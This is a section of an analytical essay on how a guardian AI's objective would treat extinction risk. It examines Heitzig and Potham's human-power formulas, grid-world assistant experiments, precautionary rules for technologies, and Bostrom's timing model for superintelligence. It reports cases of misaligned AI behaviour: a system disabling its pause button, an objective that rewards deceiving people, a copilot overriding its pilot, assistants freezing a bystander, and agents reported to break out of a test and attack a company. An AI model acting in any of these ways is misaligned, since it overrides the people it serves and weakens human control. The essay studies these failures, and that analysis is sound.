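So far each option has had a single probability of extinction. Real risks are spread over time, and how far ahead a guardian looks can reverse its decision. Background risk is danger that recurs in every period for as long as a situation lasts, such as the chance each century of a war that kills everyone. One-off risk is danger that people face once, when they move from one situation to another.

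Suppose the background risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a century. A new technology would permanently cut it to 0.01 per cent, perhaps by making engineered plagues easy to stop, but introducing it carries a one-off 1 per cent risk of extinction. After n centuries, the chance that humanity has survived is 0.999ⁿ without the technology and 0.99 × 0.9999ⁿ with it.

| Centuries | Survival without the technology | Survival with it |
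|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.90% | 98.99% |
| 11 | 98.91% | 98.89% |
| 12 | 98.81% | 98.88% |
| 100 | 90.48% | 98.01% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 89.6% |

The technology lowers the chance of survival for about the first 11 centuries and raises it after that. A guardian that gives survival lexical priority must forbid the technology if it plans for 1,000 years and introduce it if it plans for 2,000, even though its objective and estimates are the same in both cases.

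The result of a chance constraint can reverse in the same way. A limit of 0.5 per cent on any single decision blocks the technology, while a limit of 5 per cent on the total risk over 10,000 years requires it, because the total would be about 9.5 per cent without the technology and 2 per cent with it. Under worst-case planning, using and not using the technology tie at every horizon.

Without a time limit, a guardian that maximized the chance of surviving for ever would face another tie, because that chance is zero with or without the technology if the background risk never falls to zero. It could instead maximize the expected length of human history, which is about 1,000 centuries without the technology and 9,900 with it. But few people would want a guardian to take the gambles this objective allows. It would accept a one-off risk of almost 90 per cent, since even a one-in-ten chance of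 reaching the safer situation gives the same expected length as doing without the technology.

Discounting the future avoids this result but makes the decision depend again on a number that somebody has to choose. If the guardian gives each later century less weight, it rejects the technology at any discount rate above roughly 0.09 per cent a year. At the 5 per cent rate in the Danish real estate example, it would reject the technology even if the background risk were many times higher. A designer might set such a rate merely to make the calculations manageable, and that choice would determine whether the guardian forbids the technology or insists on it.

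Even a long horizon sometimes favours waiting. Waiting a century lowers the chance of survival by about 0.09 percentage points, the difference between the two background risks. If research during that century could reduce the one-off risk from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, a guardian planning for 10,000 years should wait.

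## A published human-power objective compared with the principles

The previous section measured human power in bits. That measure comes from *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which proposes an objective that makes an AI system increase people's power and spread it fairly. Heitzig and Potham revised the formulas in August 2026. Neither version explicitly sets a limit on extinction risk, but the formulas imply one, and a guardian AI with this objective would act on it.

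### From goals to a decision

The calculation has five steps. The system first estimates how well each person could reach every goal that she might possibly have. A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which she lives by the sea. Her capability C for that goal is 1 if the world is already in one of those states. Otherwise it is

C = γₕ × (average C one step later)

where the discount factor γₕ is slightly below 1. C is therefore the probability that she reaches the goal, reduced for delay. With a factor of 0.99, a goal that she is certain to reach in ten steps counts as about 0.90. The system never guesses which goal she actually has. It does need a model of how people with a given goal behave, including their mistakes, so a long and confusing menu can give her less power than a short one.

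The second step turns these capabilities into her individual power:

I = log₂ (sum over her goals of C^ζ)

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which favours reliable outcomes, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes then has 1 bit of power. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes, her capability for each outcome is one half. The squares add up to 1, so she has 0 bits.

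The third step combines everyone's power:

P = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξI))

The parameter ξ (xi) sets how strongly the system penalizes inequality. If ξ is 1, a person with 1 bit adds 1/2 to the sum and a person with 10 bits adds 1/1,024, so the system gains most by helping whoever has least. This priority follows partly from an axiom that adding an all-powerful person to the population leaves P unchanged. Heitzig and Potham adopted the axiom because they worry mainly about people losing power.

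The fourth step covers time and uncertainty:

L = −log₂ (average over possible futures of (sum over steps of γᵣ^t × 2^(−ηP))^ρ)

Here γᵣ is the system's own discount factor and t is the number of steps into the future. A larger η (eta) makes the system prefer steady power to power that rises and falls, and a larger ρ (rho) makes it more averse to uncertainty. If we call the average inside the logarithm the loss, then a higher loss gives a lower score L.

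In the last step, the system chooses an action at random, with better actions more likely. The probability of each action is proportional to its loss raised to the power −β, where β sets how strongly the system favours the best action. Heitzig and Potham call this soft maximization.

The axioms largely determine the form of these formulas, but they require only that ξ, η and ρ be positive. How the objective treats extinction depends on exactly these three numbers.

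### The extinction risk it accepts

Heitzig and Potham do not work out this attitude, but it takes only a few lines. Suppose that a dead person has zero bits, that the guardian makes a single decision, and that nothing else threatens humanity. There are n people, each with I bits. If the guardian refuses an activity, the loss is n^(ηρ) × 2^(−ξηρI). If everyone dies, the loss is n^(ηρ). Now let the activity kill everyone with probability p and otherwise give everyone unlimited power, which adds nothing to the loss. Its expected loss is p × n^(ηρ), so the guardian prefers it only if

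p < 2^(−ξηρI)

The size of the population cancels out. With ξ and η at 1, the highest acceptable risks are as follows.

| Power of each person now | For one extra bit each, ρ = 1 | For an unlimited gain, ρ = 1 | For an unlimited gain, ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 in 3 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 |
| 5 bits | 1 in 63 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 10 bits | 1 in 2,047 | 1 in 1,024 | about 1 in a million |
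| 20 bits | about 1 in 2 million | about 1 in a million | about 1 in a trillion |

Unlike an uncapped fixed penalty on extinction, this objective limits the acceptable risk. At 10 bits, one extra bit for everyone justifies about half the risk that an unlimited gain would. This makes it much harder to justify a large risk by promising enormous benefits.

As ρ grows, the worst outcome dominates the loss and the acceptable risk falls towards zero. The guardian behaves almost as if survival had lexical priority, so it avoids the tie that leaves plain maximin unable to choose. If refusing an activity carries no danger of its own, this is close to the strong precautionary principle. Even with ρ at 1, the highest acceptable risk at 20 bits is about one in a million, and the makers of the contagious malaria vaccine could hardly show that their risk was lower.

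A guardian using this objective would impose the curfew in the earlier choice between refusing everything, two microbes and a curfew. People in that example had about 100 bits of power, and with all three parameters at 1 the loss depends almost entirely on the probability of extinction. The curfew lowers that probability from 0.05 to 0.04 per cent, so the guardian would choose it even if it left people with 14 bits instead of 90. That would cut the goals they could reach from about 10³⁰ to about 16,000.

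Under the same formula, the guardian accepts more risk when people have little power. If everyone had 1 bit, it would accept an even chance of extinction for a large enough gain. Inequality also raises the risk it accepts. If nine people in ten have 10 bits and the tenth has only 1, the ceiling with all parameters at 1 is the average of 2^(−I) over everyone, or about 5.1 per cent. That is more than fifty times the ceiling when everyone has 10 bits. The guardian would risk the lives of the better-off majority to help the minority, though only if it had no safer way of helping them. This is closest to the proactionary principle, because the formula fully counts the harm of leaving people as they are.

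The objective can trade lives for options. With ξ at 1 and everyone at 10 bits, one extra bit for every survivor would offset the certain death of one person in 2,047, or about 3.9 million out of 8 billion. Heitzig and Potham did build in some protection. They prove that if no more than 2^ξ − 1 other people start with 1 bit each, no gain to them can make up for taking away a person's last bit. If ξ is 1, that protects a person against gains to only one other. Protecting them against gains to 8 billion others would take a ξ of about 33.

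When people have 10 bits of power each, a ξ of 4 is enough to stop the AI from trading even one death for an extra bit for everyone else. But it also lowers the ceiling on acceptable extinction risk at 10 bits from about one in a thousand to one in a trillion. Designers could offset this with a smaller η or ρ, but η also governs fairness between the present and the future, and the loss has a convenient step-by-step formula only when ρ is 1.

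All of these figures depend on how many bits a person has, which depends on how finely the designers divide her possible goals. If they add one more yes-or-no detail that everyone can control, such as the colour of the front door, each goal splits into two, everyone gains a bit, and the acceptable risk of extinction halves, though nobody's life has changed much. Ten such details would cut the acceptable risk about a thousandfold. Heitzig and Potham recognise the general danger, and their appendix describes an alternative in which the possible goals are the states in the system's model of the world. The number of bits then depends on how detailed that model is.

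### What a death counts for

Neither version defines the power of the dead, so neither assumes that a dead person has zero bits. The closest case is in the 2025 appendix, where the system can give a person a pill that puts her into a permanent coma. Heitzig and Potham give someone in a coma exactly one reachable goal, staying alive, which gives her zero bits of power. A dead person can't reach even that goal, so her power would be minus infinity and any chance of her death would produce an infinite loss, the same problem that comes from treating ruin as infinitely bad.

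Their other assumptions prevent this. The revised version requires every state of the world to satisfy at least one possible goal, so nobody's power falls below zero bits. But a person's power can stay above zero after death, because some goals are about the world rather than the person, such as clean rivers or an end to war, and a planet without people might satisfy them. If such a planet satisfies four of each person's possible goals, everyone has 2 bits after extinction, and the ceiling at 10 bits rises from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 256.

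A more serious problem arises if extinction ends the model. The revised version describes the world as a game with final states, and extinction would naturally be one of them. The guardian would then count the loss from extinction only once, while survival would add a small loss at every step. With all three parameters at 1, each step at 10 bits adds a loss of 1/1,024. For a very patient guardian, with a discount factor of 0.9999, an endless future at that level adds up to a loss of about 9.8, compared with 1 for extinction. The guardian would therefore rank immediate extinction above any survival at that level that lasts longer than about 1,080 steps, or about three years if a step is a day.

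One of the axioms explains this odd result. It requires that adding a final step in which everybody is all-powerful leave the score unchanged, so a future that stops scores the same as one that continues with everybody all-powerful. Similarly, if the dead drop out of the sum, a missing person adds nothing to the loss, just like an all-powerful one, so every death would improve the score.

A less patient guardian avoids the first problem, since at a discount factor of 0.99 endless survival adds up to only 0.098, but short-sightedness is a poor safeguard in a machine meant to protect humanity for centuries. It is better to keep the dead in the sum and repeat the state of extinction at every step, as Heitzig and Potham already do with the coma. For the patient guardian, extinction then adds up to 10,000 instead of 1, and the ceiling is 1 in 1,024 again. So the objective can protect survival,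 but only if whoever writes the model of the world makes this choice correctly, and the formulas for power would not reveal a mistake.

### Unlikely is not forbidden

Even with a correct model, the guardian would not refuse every dangerous act, because soft maximization gives every available action some probability. In their 2025 experiment, Heitzig and Potham set β to 5. With that value and everyone at 10 bits, an act that would certainly kill everyone has 1,024 times the loss of carrying on, so the guardian is 1,024⁵ (about a million billion) times less likely to choose it.

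Smaller risks are more worrying. Consider an act with no benefit and a 1 in 1,024 chance of killing everyone. Its loss is only about twice the loss of doing nothing, so the guardian is 2⁵ = 32 times less likely to choose it. Given only these two options, the guardian would take the risk about 3 per cent of the time. Over a thousand such decisions, it would do so about 30 times, for a total chance of extinction of roughly 3 per cent. No precautionary principle permits this, and neither does the proactionary principle, which requires a benefit.

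In a similar case in the 2025 appendix, a robot opens a series of boxes full of switches and hands over the ones a human can use, which increases her power. Some switches destroy the world, and these become more common with each box. Since the robot may flip one by accident, the risk of opening another box eventually outweighs the gain. A robot with a lower β reaches this point earlier, because it expects to make more mistakes, but it is also more likely to open the next box anyway. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could plan as if it were error-prone and then act more reliably than it had assumed.

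There is a good reason the paper doesn't make β enormous. The measure almost certainly misses something important about power, and a system that pursued it without restraint might sacrifice whatever it leaves out. A guardian could avoid this dilemma with a separate veto that removes the most dangerous actions before the random choice. That would add a chance constraint, whose limit is usually difficult to choose.

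### Pills, orders and off-switches

Heitzig and Potham expect the objective to produce several kinds of cautious behaviour. For example, they expect the system to withhold the means of self-harm unless it believes the person most probably won't use them. In the coma example, it weighs the small increase in power from owning the pill against the permanent loss from swallowing it. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a person who can reach about 100 goals, it hands over the pill only if the chance that she takes it at any given step is below roughly one in a million. They also hypothesise, without proof, that the system will be even more reluctant to supply the means of harming others.

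The system would also ask for confirmation before obeying. In the paper's example, a person wants the system to do either A or B and gives the wrong order one time in ten. If the system obeys at once, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 89.1 per cent. One request for confirmation raises it to 96.4 per cent, but a second lowers it to 95.8 per cent because it adds delay and more chances of error, so the system asks once. In the 2025 version, which discounted delay differently, the system asks twice. The example assumes a system that gives no weight to later human power. A system that did would ask more often when the act is irreversible, because waiting keeps her choice open.

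Finally, the system would usually disable a button that destroys it but leave a pause button working, because people would lose its help permanently if it were destroyed and only temporarily if it were paused. It would disable the pause button too if it expected people to use it a lot or thought its help extremely valuable. In a simulation where a person's power is 100 with the system's help and 90 without it, the system disables the pause button once the chance of a pause at each step passes roughly 1 in 11.

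All three behaviours arise because a permanent loss of power adds to the loss at every later step, which makes the system much more careful about irreversible changes than about temporary ones. This caution resembles Sunstein's argument from option value and needs no special rule about catastrophe. A person who wants the pill gets it if the system's estimate of her behaviour is low enough, and she may be unable to know or contest that estimate.

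Heitzig and Potham also describe a less benign case, in which the objective gives the system a reason to deceive people. Two people would each do better by being stubborn if the other gave way. If they judge each other correctly, one reaches her goal for certain and the other succeeds one time in three. If the system makes each believe that the other will be stubborn, both give way, and each succeeds three times in four. The objective scores the second outcome higher. Heitzig and Potham propose an extra penalty for false beliefs as a possible remedy.

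### What the experiments tested

The evidence that an AI can learn to pursue this objective comes from one small experiment in the 2025 version. The researchers placed a robot and a simulated human in a grid world, with a locked door between the human and most of the squares. The human wanted to reach one square, but the robot did not know which. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

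The result is impressive because nobody had rewarded the robot for touching the key or opening the door. But nobody in that world could die, and every new option was harmless, so the runs don't show how the system would handle a dangerous one. With the experiment's parameters (ξ at 1, η at 1.1 and an ordinary average over uncertain futures), the extinction ceiling at 10 bits would be about 1 in 2,000. The revised version contains no experiment, and Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people and independent attempts to make the approach fail.

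Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* and found a serious side effect. Their grid worlds contain an assistant, the user it serves and a bystander. They measured power differently, by how much information a person's actions carry about what happens three steps later. They trained assistants either to maximize the user's power or to infer the user's goal and help with it, then checked whether the bystander had less power than with an assistant that moved at random.

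The table shows how often the bystander lost power, in 100 random layouts for each row.

| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's power | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts, the assistant stayed on the square that the bystander was trying to reach. In others, the bystander started the game trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant didn't move the box because freeing him did nothing for the user. When the assistant could freeze people, the one that inferred goals froze the bystander whenever he moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated his movements as noise. The assistant that maximized power had less reason to freeze him, since it already assumed that he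 would move at random.

These results do not count directly against Heitzig and Potham's objective, which includes everyone and gives the most weight to whoever has the least power. Their system would probably help the trapped bystander first. Yang and colleagues tried a simple version of this remedy, training an assistant on the sum of both people's power. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, his power rose in 52 per cent and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. They add that nobody has a correct answer to how much weight each person should get.

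The main danger for a guardian AI is that the objective's list of people may be incomplete. The objective gives the guardian no reason to protect anyone left out, as with the bystander. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties over who counts as human when a system affects very large populations. For a guardian, the most obvious omission would be people not yet born, whose power depends entirely on whether the species survives.

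### Keeping people's options open against their will

An AI that values people's options may stop them from using those options up. Yuqing Du and colleagues saw this on a small scale in 2020, in a simulated lunar lander that a pilot and a computer copilot flew together. When the researchers gave too much weight to the pilot's power, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because landing would have ended the pilot's ability to go elsewhere.

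Supporters of such objectives blame the game's short horizon. In a longer game, a hovering craft would run out of fuel and crash, so landing would preserve more options. They also argue that nearly every long-term aim requires power, so an AI could serve people's long-term aims without knowing what they are. It would have to learn only their short-term tastes, which should be easier. Much apparent waste also trades one kind of power for another, as when somebody spends money on a dinner with friends and strengthens the friendships.

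Critics accept some of this but think it misses the point of having power. People want fun, love and adventure for their own sake. An AI with the objective of making people powerful has a reason to turn them into people who accumulate power and never use it, whatever they cared about at the start. Freedom also includes being able to commit oneself by giving up options on purpose, as a protester does when she chains herself to a tree.

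Suicide is the hardest case. Supporters consider it a success when an AI prevents suicide, and they describe a happy man whose brain tumour makes him want to die. Before the tumour, he would have wanted someone to intervene, and he would probably prefer a cure to death even now. The argument is persuasive for him but much weaker for a woman who has lived contentedly for 500 years and calmly decides that this is enough. If she has to overpower or outwit the AI to carry out her decision, it has not given her control over her own life.

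In the coma pill case, Heitzig and Potham's objective seems to favor precaution. The system counts her ability to choose death as a small part of her power, and it would leave her that choice only if she were nearly certain not to use it. Their argument that the system eventually obeys orders doesn't settle this case, because their example ignores the power that people lose afterwards.

Even if all of humanity, at 10 bits each, wanted to accept a 1 per cent risk of extinction for a cure for ageing, the ceiling of 1 in 1,024 would still apply, because the formulas use people's possible goals rather than their actual ones. Heitzig and Potham mention a middle course in which the system starts out ignorant of people's goals and gradually learns them, giving more weight to the likely ones. Considered wishes would then count for more, but the system would have to judge which wishes are real and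 lasting, which is the kind of guess they designed the objective to avoid.

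## What each rule would forbid for a whole civilization

Because a guardian AI's refusals would cover everyone, the choice of rule would determine which technologies humanity has. Six activities show how far the rules differ:

- superintelligent AI, meaning machines that far outperform people at nearly all intellectual tasks;
- mirror bacteria, cells whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life;
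- research that makes viruses or bacteria more infectious or more deadly in order to study them;
- solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space;
- nuclear power;
- life extension, meaning medicines that slow or reverse ageing.

In the table, "survival first" means lexical priority for human survival. That rule has two columns because the answer can depend on whether the guardian plans for 50 years or 10,000. The facts are disputed in most of these cases, and someone with different estimates would fill in some boxes differently.

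| Activity | Weak precaution | Strong precaution | Catastrophic precaution | Proactionary principle | Survival first, 50 years | Survival first, 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | No verdict | Ban | Ban | Permit unless the risk proves significant | Ban | Wait, then build |
| Mirror bacteria | Ban, since it costs little | Ban | Ban | Probably ban | Ban and inspect | Ban and inspect |
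| Making pathogens more dangerous | Stricter containment | Ban | Probably ban | Permit, with liability | Probably ban | May require it |
| Solar geoengineering | No verdict | Ban | Small tests only | Test, then expand | Probably ban | May require it |
| Nuclear power | Safeguards | Ban | Permit | Permit | Depends on tiny risks | Depends on tiny risks |
| Life extension | No objection | Ban | Permit | Permit | Depends on tiny risks | Depends on tiny risks |

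The rules come closest to agreeing on mirror bacteria, because people lose little by not making them and face no known danger from going without them. The strong principle is almost the only rule that forbids nuclear power and life extension, which can do harm but are unlikely to destroy humanity. The rules disagree most on the other three cases, because either going ahead or holding back could lead to disaster.

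### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both, though nobody has made one. Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (2024) that immune systems might largely miss a mirror cell, because they recognize invaders partly by the shape of their molecules. Viruses that prey on bacteria might also largely fail to infect it. The cells could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through soil and water with few natural enemies.

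The scientists asked that nobody create such organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This is close to the strong principle, applied to a single technology. Following it also gives up little. Mirror proteins might make long-lasting drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. Taleb and colleagues recommend changing plans in this way wherever ruin is possible, until it is no longer among the outcomes. In practice, even the weak principle leads to a ban here, because a ban is cost-effective and uncertainty is no reason to postpone it.

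The proactionary verdict is the least certain, because the scientists can describe how a mirror bacterium would do harm but have no organism to test, so they cannot say how probable the harm is. If the guardian decided that they had not shown a significant probability of harm, it could not consider a ban, however little would be lost by banning the work.

A guardian that put survival first would have to refuse applications, inspect laboratories, and perhaps control the sale of the equipment, because one laboratory that ignored the ban could undo it.

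### Nuclear power and life extension

The world has roughly 400 reactors. On the American estimate of 1975, they would have between one accident like Three Mile Island every 60 years or so and about three every two years. The actual record, with major accidents in 1979, 1986 and 2011, falls within that range. If "safe" means that a reactor will never melt down, no operator could show that its reactors are safe, so a guardian that followed the strong principle would close them. The studies of Japan and Germany suggest that the power sources that replaced them could kill many people.

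A guardian following the catastrophic principle, as Taleb and colleagues apply it, would weigh a reactor's costs against its benefits. A proactionary guardian would permit reactors and make their operators pay for accidents.

A rule that puts survival first would make the guardian minimize the chance of extinction before considering anything else. A meltdown cannot kill everyone, so reactors affect that chance only indirectly. They might help more countries make nuclear weapons, but they might also reduce the damage from climate change. If the guardian estimates that reactors add two in a million to the chance of extinction through war and remove one in a million by limiting climate change, it must close every reactor in the world, however many people the extra pollution would kill. If the two estimates were swapped, it would have to build more reactors, whether or not anyone wanted them.

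Life extension raises a similar difficulty. People who expect to live for centuries might take more care over distant dangers, while a dictator who never aged might rule forever and start a war that ends civilization. Nobody has good evidence for either effect, but the two are unlikely to cancel out exactly, so the guardian would use guesses about which is larger to decide whether people may have the medicine.

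Under the strong principle, the makers of an anti-ageing drug would need a hundred-year trial to show that it is safe for people who live an extra hundred years. Patients would die in the meantime, which is Harris and Holm's paradox of precaution. The other rules are less likely to forbid the drug, because doctors can give it to a few volunteers first, and one patient's side effects don't spread to the rest.

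### Research on more dangerous pathogens

Some virologists alter a virus to learn which changes would let it spread more easily between people. They hope to recognize a dangerous natural strain early and prepare vaccines against it, but the altered virus might escape. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby (2014) estimated that one year of such work on influenza in one laboratory has a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic. They estimated the expected deaths at between 2,000 and 1.4 million per laboratory-year. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who had done such experiments, replied that the chance at his own laboratory was many orders of magnitude smaller.

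If the proactionary principle treats a probability as significant only when it exceeds one in a thousand, the guardian permits a year's work at any one laboratory even on Lipsitch and Inglesby's higher estimate, so the dispute doesn't affect its decision. But ten laboratories working for ten years would have a combined chance of between 1 and 9.5 per cent of starting a pandemic. A guardian that judged each laboratory's work one year at a time would never consider this combined risk.

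Whether the catastrophic principle applies depends on how its designers define catastrophe. An influenza pandemic could kill tens of millions of people without threatening the species. If only extinction counts, the guardian would weigh the research's expected deaths against the lives it saved. On the most favourable of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates, it would permit the research only if it saved at least 2,000 lives per laboratory-year. If any harm that can spread worldwide counts, as Taleb and colleagues prefer, the guardian would ban the work until its sponsors showed with near-certainty that it was safe.

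But over 10,000 years, somebody may well release an engineered plague, and the experiments might provide the vaccine against it. A guardian that put the civilization's survival first would then have to keep the research going, probably at one isolated site, even if it expected leaks to kill more people than the research saved in years without such a plague.

### Solar geoengineering

In the most discussed form of solar geoengineering, aircraft would release fine particles high in the atmosphere. The volcano Pinatubo did something similar in 1991 and cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or two. The particles might shift rainfall or damage the ozone layer. If people kept emitting greenhouse gases and then suddenly stopped spraying, much of the warming the particles had prevented would return within a decade or two.

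In 2010 the parties to the United Nations Convention on Biological Diversity invoked the precautionary approach and agreed, in a non-binding decision, that nobody should carry out geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is an adequate scientific basis for it. They made an exception for small controlled studies. The decision resembles the strong precautionary principle, but the exception lets scientists gather some of the evidence that a full ban would block.

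The weak principle can support either spraying or restricting it. Global warming threatens serious and irreversible damage, so uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection, which might include spraying. But spraying also threatens serious damage, so uncertainty about its side effects is no reason to postpone restrictions on it. Because spraying is both a danger and a precaution, a guardian could not settle the question by classifying it as one or the other.

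Under the catastrophic principle, the guardian would compare the two dangers, which Stefánsson thinks people can sometimes do without exact probabilities. Taleb and colleagues would probably be harder to persuade. They point out that mass extinctions have come from rare events, such as meteorite impacts and volcanic eruptions, whose effects spread around the globe through the air and oceans. Particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere would spread the same way. A test with a few kilograms of particles avoids this problem, but it can't reveal much about how a worldwide programme would affect the monsoon.

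A guardian that put survival over the next 50 years first would probably refuse to allow the spraying, since warming is unlikely to cause extinction that soon and a sudden halt would add a new danger. A guardian with a longer horizon might require the spraying if it thought extreme warming could eventually kill everyone. It would also have to count the yearly risk of a sudden halt. If that risk were one in a thousand, a 200-year programme would have an 18 per cent chance of ending abruptly.

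### A ban until there is consensus

Many people have asked for something close to strong precaution towards AI. In October 2025 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last at least until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By July 2026 the list had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from another group's petition.

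The ban resembles the strong principle because it stays in place by default unless someone produces evidence. The signatories' worries also go well beyond extinction, to lost jobs, lost liberties and threats to national security, so they don't require the threat of a catastrophe in the narrow sense. But the ban differs from the strong principle in three ways. It covers only one technology and doesn't restrict other AI tools, which the organizers hope will bring health and prosperity. It separately requires public support, so a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would remain illegal if most people did not want it. And the signatories ask that nobody lift the ban until both conditions hold, but they don't promise to lift it afterwards.

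The second condition may be harder to meet. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64 per cent agreed with the call and 5 per cent supported the status quo in the organizers' own polling. The organizers campaign for a ban, so they aren't neutral pollsters, but the gap is large.

On the first condition, Druzin and colleagues find no scientific consensus about whether AI threatens humanity's existence. In a 2022 survey that they cite, more than a third of the AI researchers who answered thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They add that most experts who warn of extinction do not call it likely, but argue that the risk is unclear and cannot be dismissed. With opinion this divided, a guardian that required consensus on safety would forbid superintelligence, while one that required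 consensus on danger would allow it.

### Bostrom on the people who die waiting

The strong principle does not count the people who die during a ban. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes them central to its calculation. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to dangerous surgery for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, because the patient could die during the operation but will also die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing if it went well.

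He counts only people who are already alive. His simplest model gives them an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that everybody's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which implies an average of 1,400 more years. If launching a superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

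(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to one third. By comparison, Heitzig and Potham's human-power objective would accept a risk of at most about one in a thousand when everyone has 10 bits of power.

The 97 per cent limit depends on an average that few people would use to make decisions about their own lives. At that risk, by far the most likely result is that everyone dies immediately, but a small chance of very long lives offsets this in the average. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. His later models account for this reluctance, and for the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer.

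The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. "Now" means people alive today do best, on average, if the launch happens as soon as possible. With a discount, the model gives less weight to years of life further in the future.

| How the risk changes while people wait | Starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
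| Falls by a tenth a year, no discount | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Falls by a tenth a year, 3% discount | Now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Falls by a hundredth a year, no discount | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years |
| Falls by a hundredth a year, 3% discount | Now | Now | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| Never falls, 3% discount | Now | Now | Never | Never |

These figures depend on a simplification that makes waiting look worse than it is. Bostrom gives everyone a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which fits an average of 40 remaining years. But 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or about 0.75 per cent of the people alive. If the risk falls by a tenth each year and there is no discount, immediate launch is best in his model at any starting risk below about 19 per cent. With the actual death rate, that limit would be about 6 per cent, and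 the eight-month wait at a starting risk of 20 per cent would become several years. His figure becomes more accurate later, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

Bostrom also assumes that mortality drops as soon as the launch succeeds. Elsewhere he doubts that systems just short of superintelligence could reduce deaths quickly, because new medicines have to pass long clinical trials. A superintelligence might shorten those trials, but it would probably still need some time to reduce deaths, and any such delay weakens the case for an early launch.

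In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly, pause for some months or a few years, and only then deploy it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers learn most about safety from the actual system, so a short pause at that stage is worth more than a long one before it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on this first step, which would remove the best source of evidence for the consensus it demands. But Bostrom's plan works only if the finished system stays contained during the pause. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were far weaker than a superintelligence, so the incident is evidence that the pause itself may be dangerous.

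Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. People might pause too early and refuse to pause again when it would help. Less careful developers might carry on in secret, or a temporary pause might become a permanent ban. He also thinks the old, the sick and the poor should usually prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable should, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

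The calculation changes if people find another way to live longer. Bostrom thinks that if everyone became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch. People would face no more risk of death during that wait than they now face in less than 10 years. A guardian could therefore make its ban on superintelligence easier to bear by permitting life extension, but the strong principle would forbid both.

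The mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself imply any policy, and he leaves the interests of future generations, which could reverse the conclusion, for later work. In 2003 he argued that even a very long delay in technology can be best for humanity if it lowers the chance of extinction, and his maxipok rule supports the same view.

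### The 2026 dispute over pacing AI

The political argument has mostly been about shorter delays. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They complained that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow progress deliberately (Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they were asking for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown.

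The letter therefore fits none of the strict rules. It comes closest to Sunstein's argument from option value, because its signatories want to keep open a choice that may soon disappear. It would also satisfy the weak principle, since preparing the tools is a fairly cheap way to protect against a danger that nobody can yet measure. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the research group AI Futures Project, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, may build AI systems above a specified level of ability.

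No company expects to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to two prisoners who each gain by betraying the other, although both would do better by cooperating. A company that slows down alone loses its place to its rivals without removing the danger.

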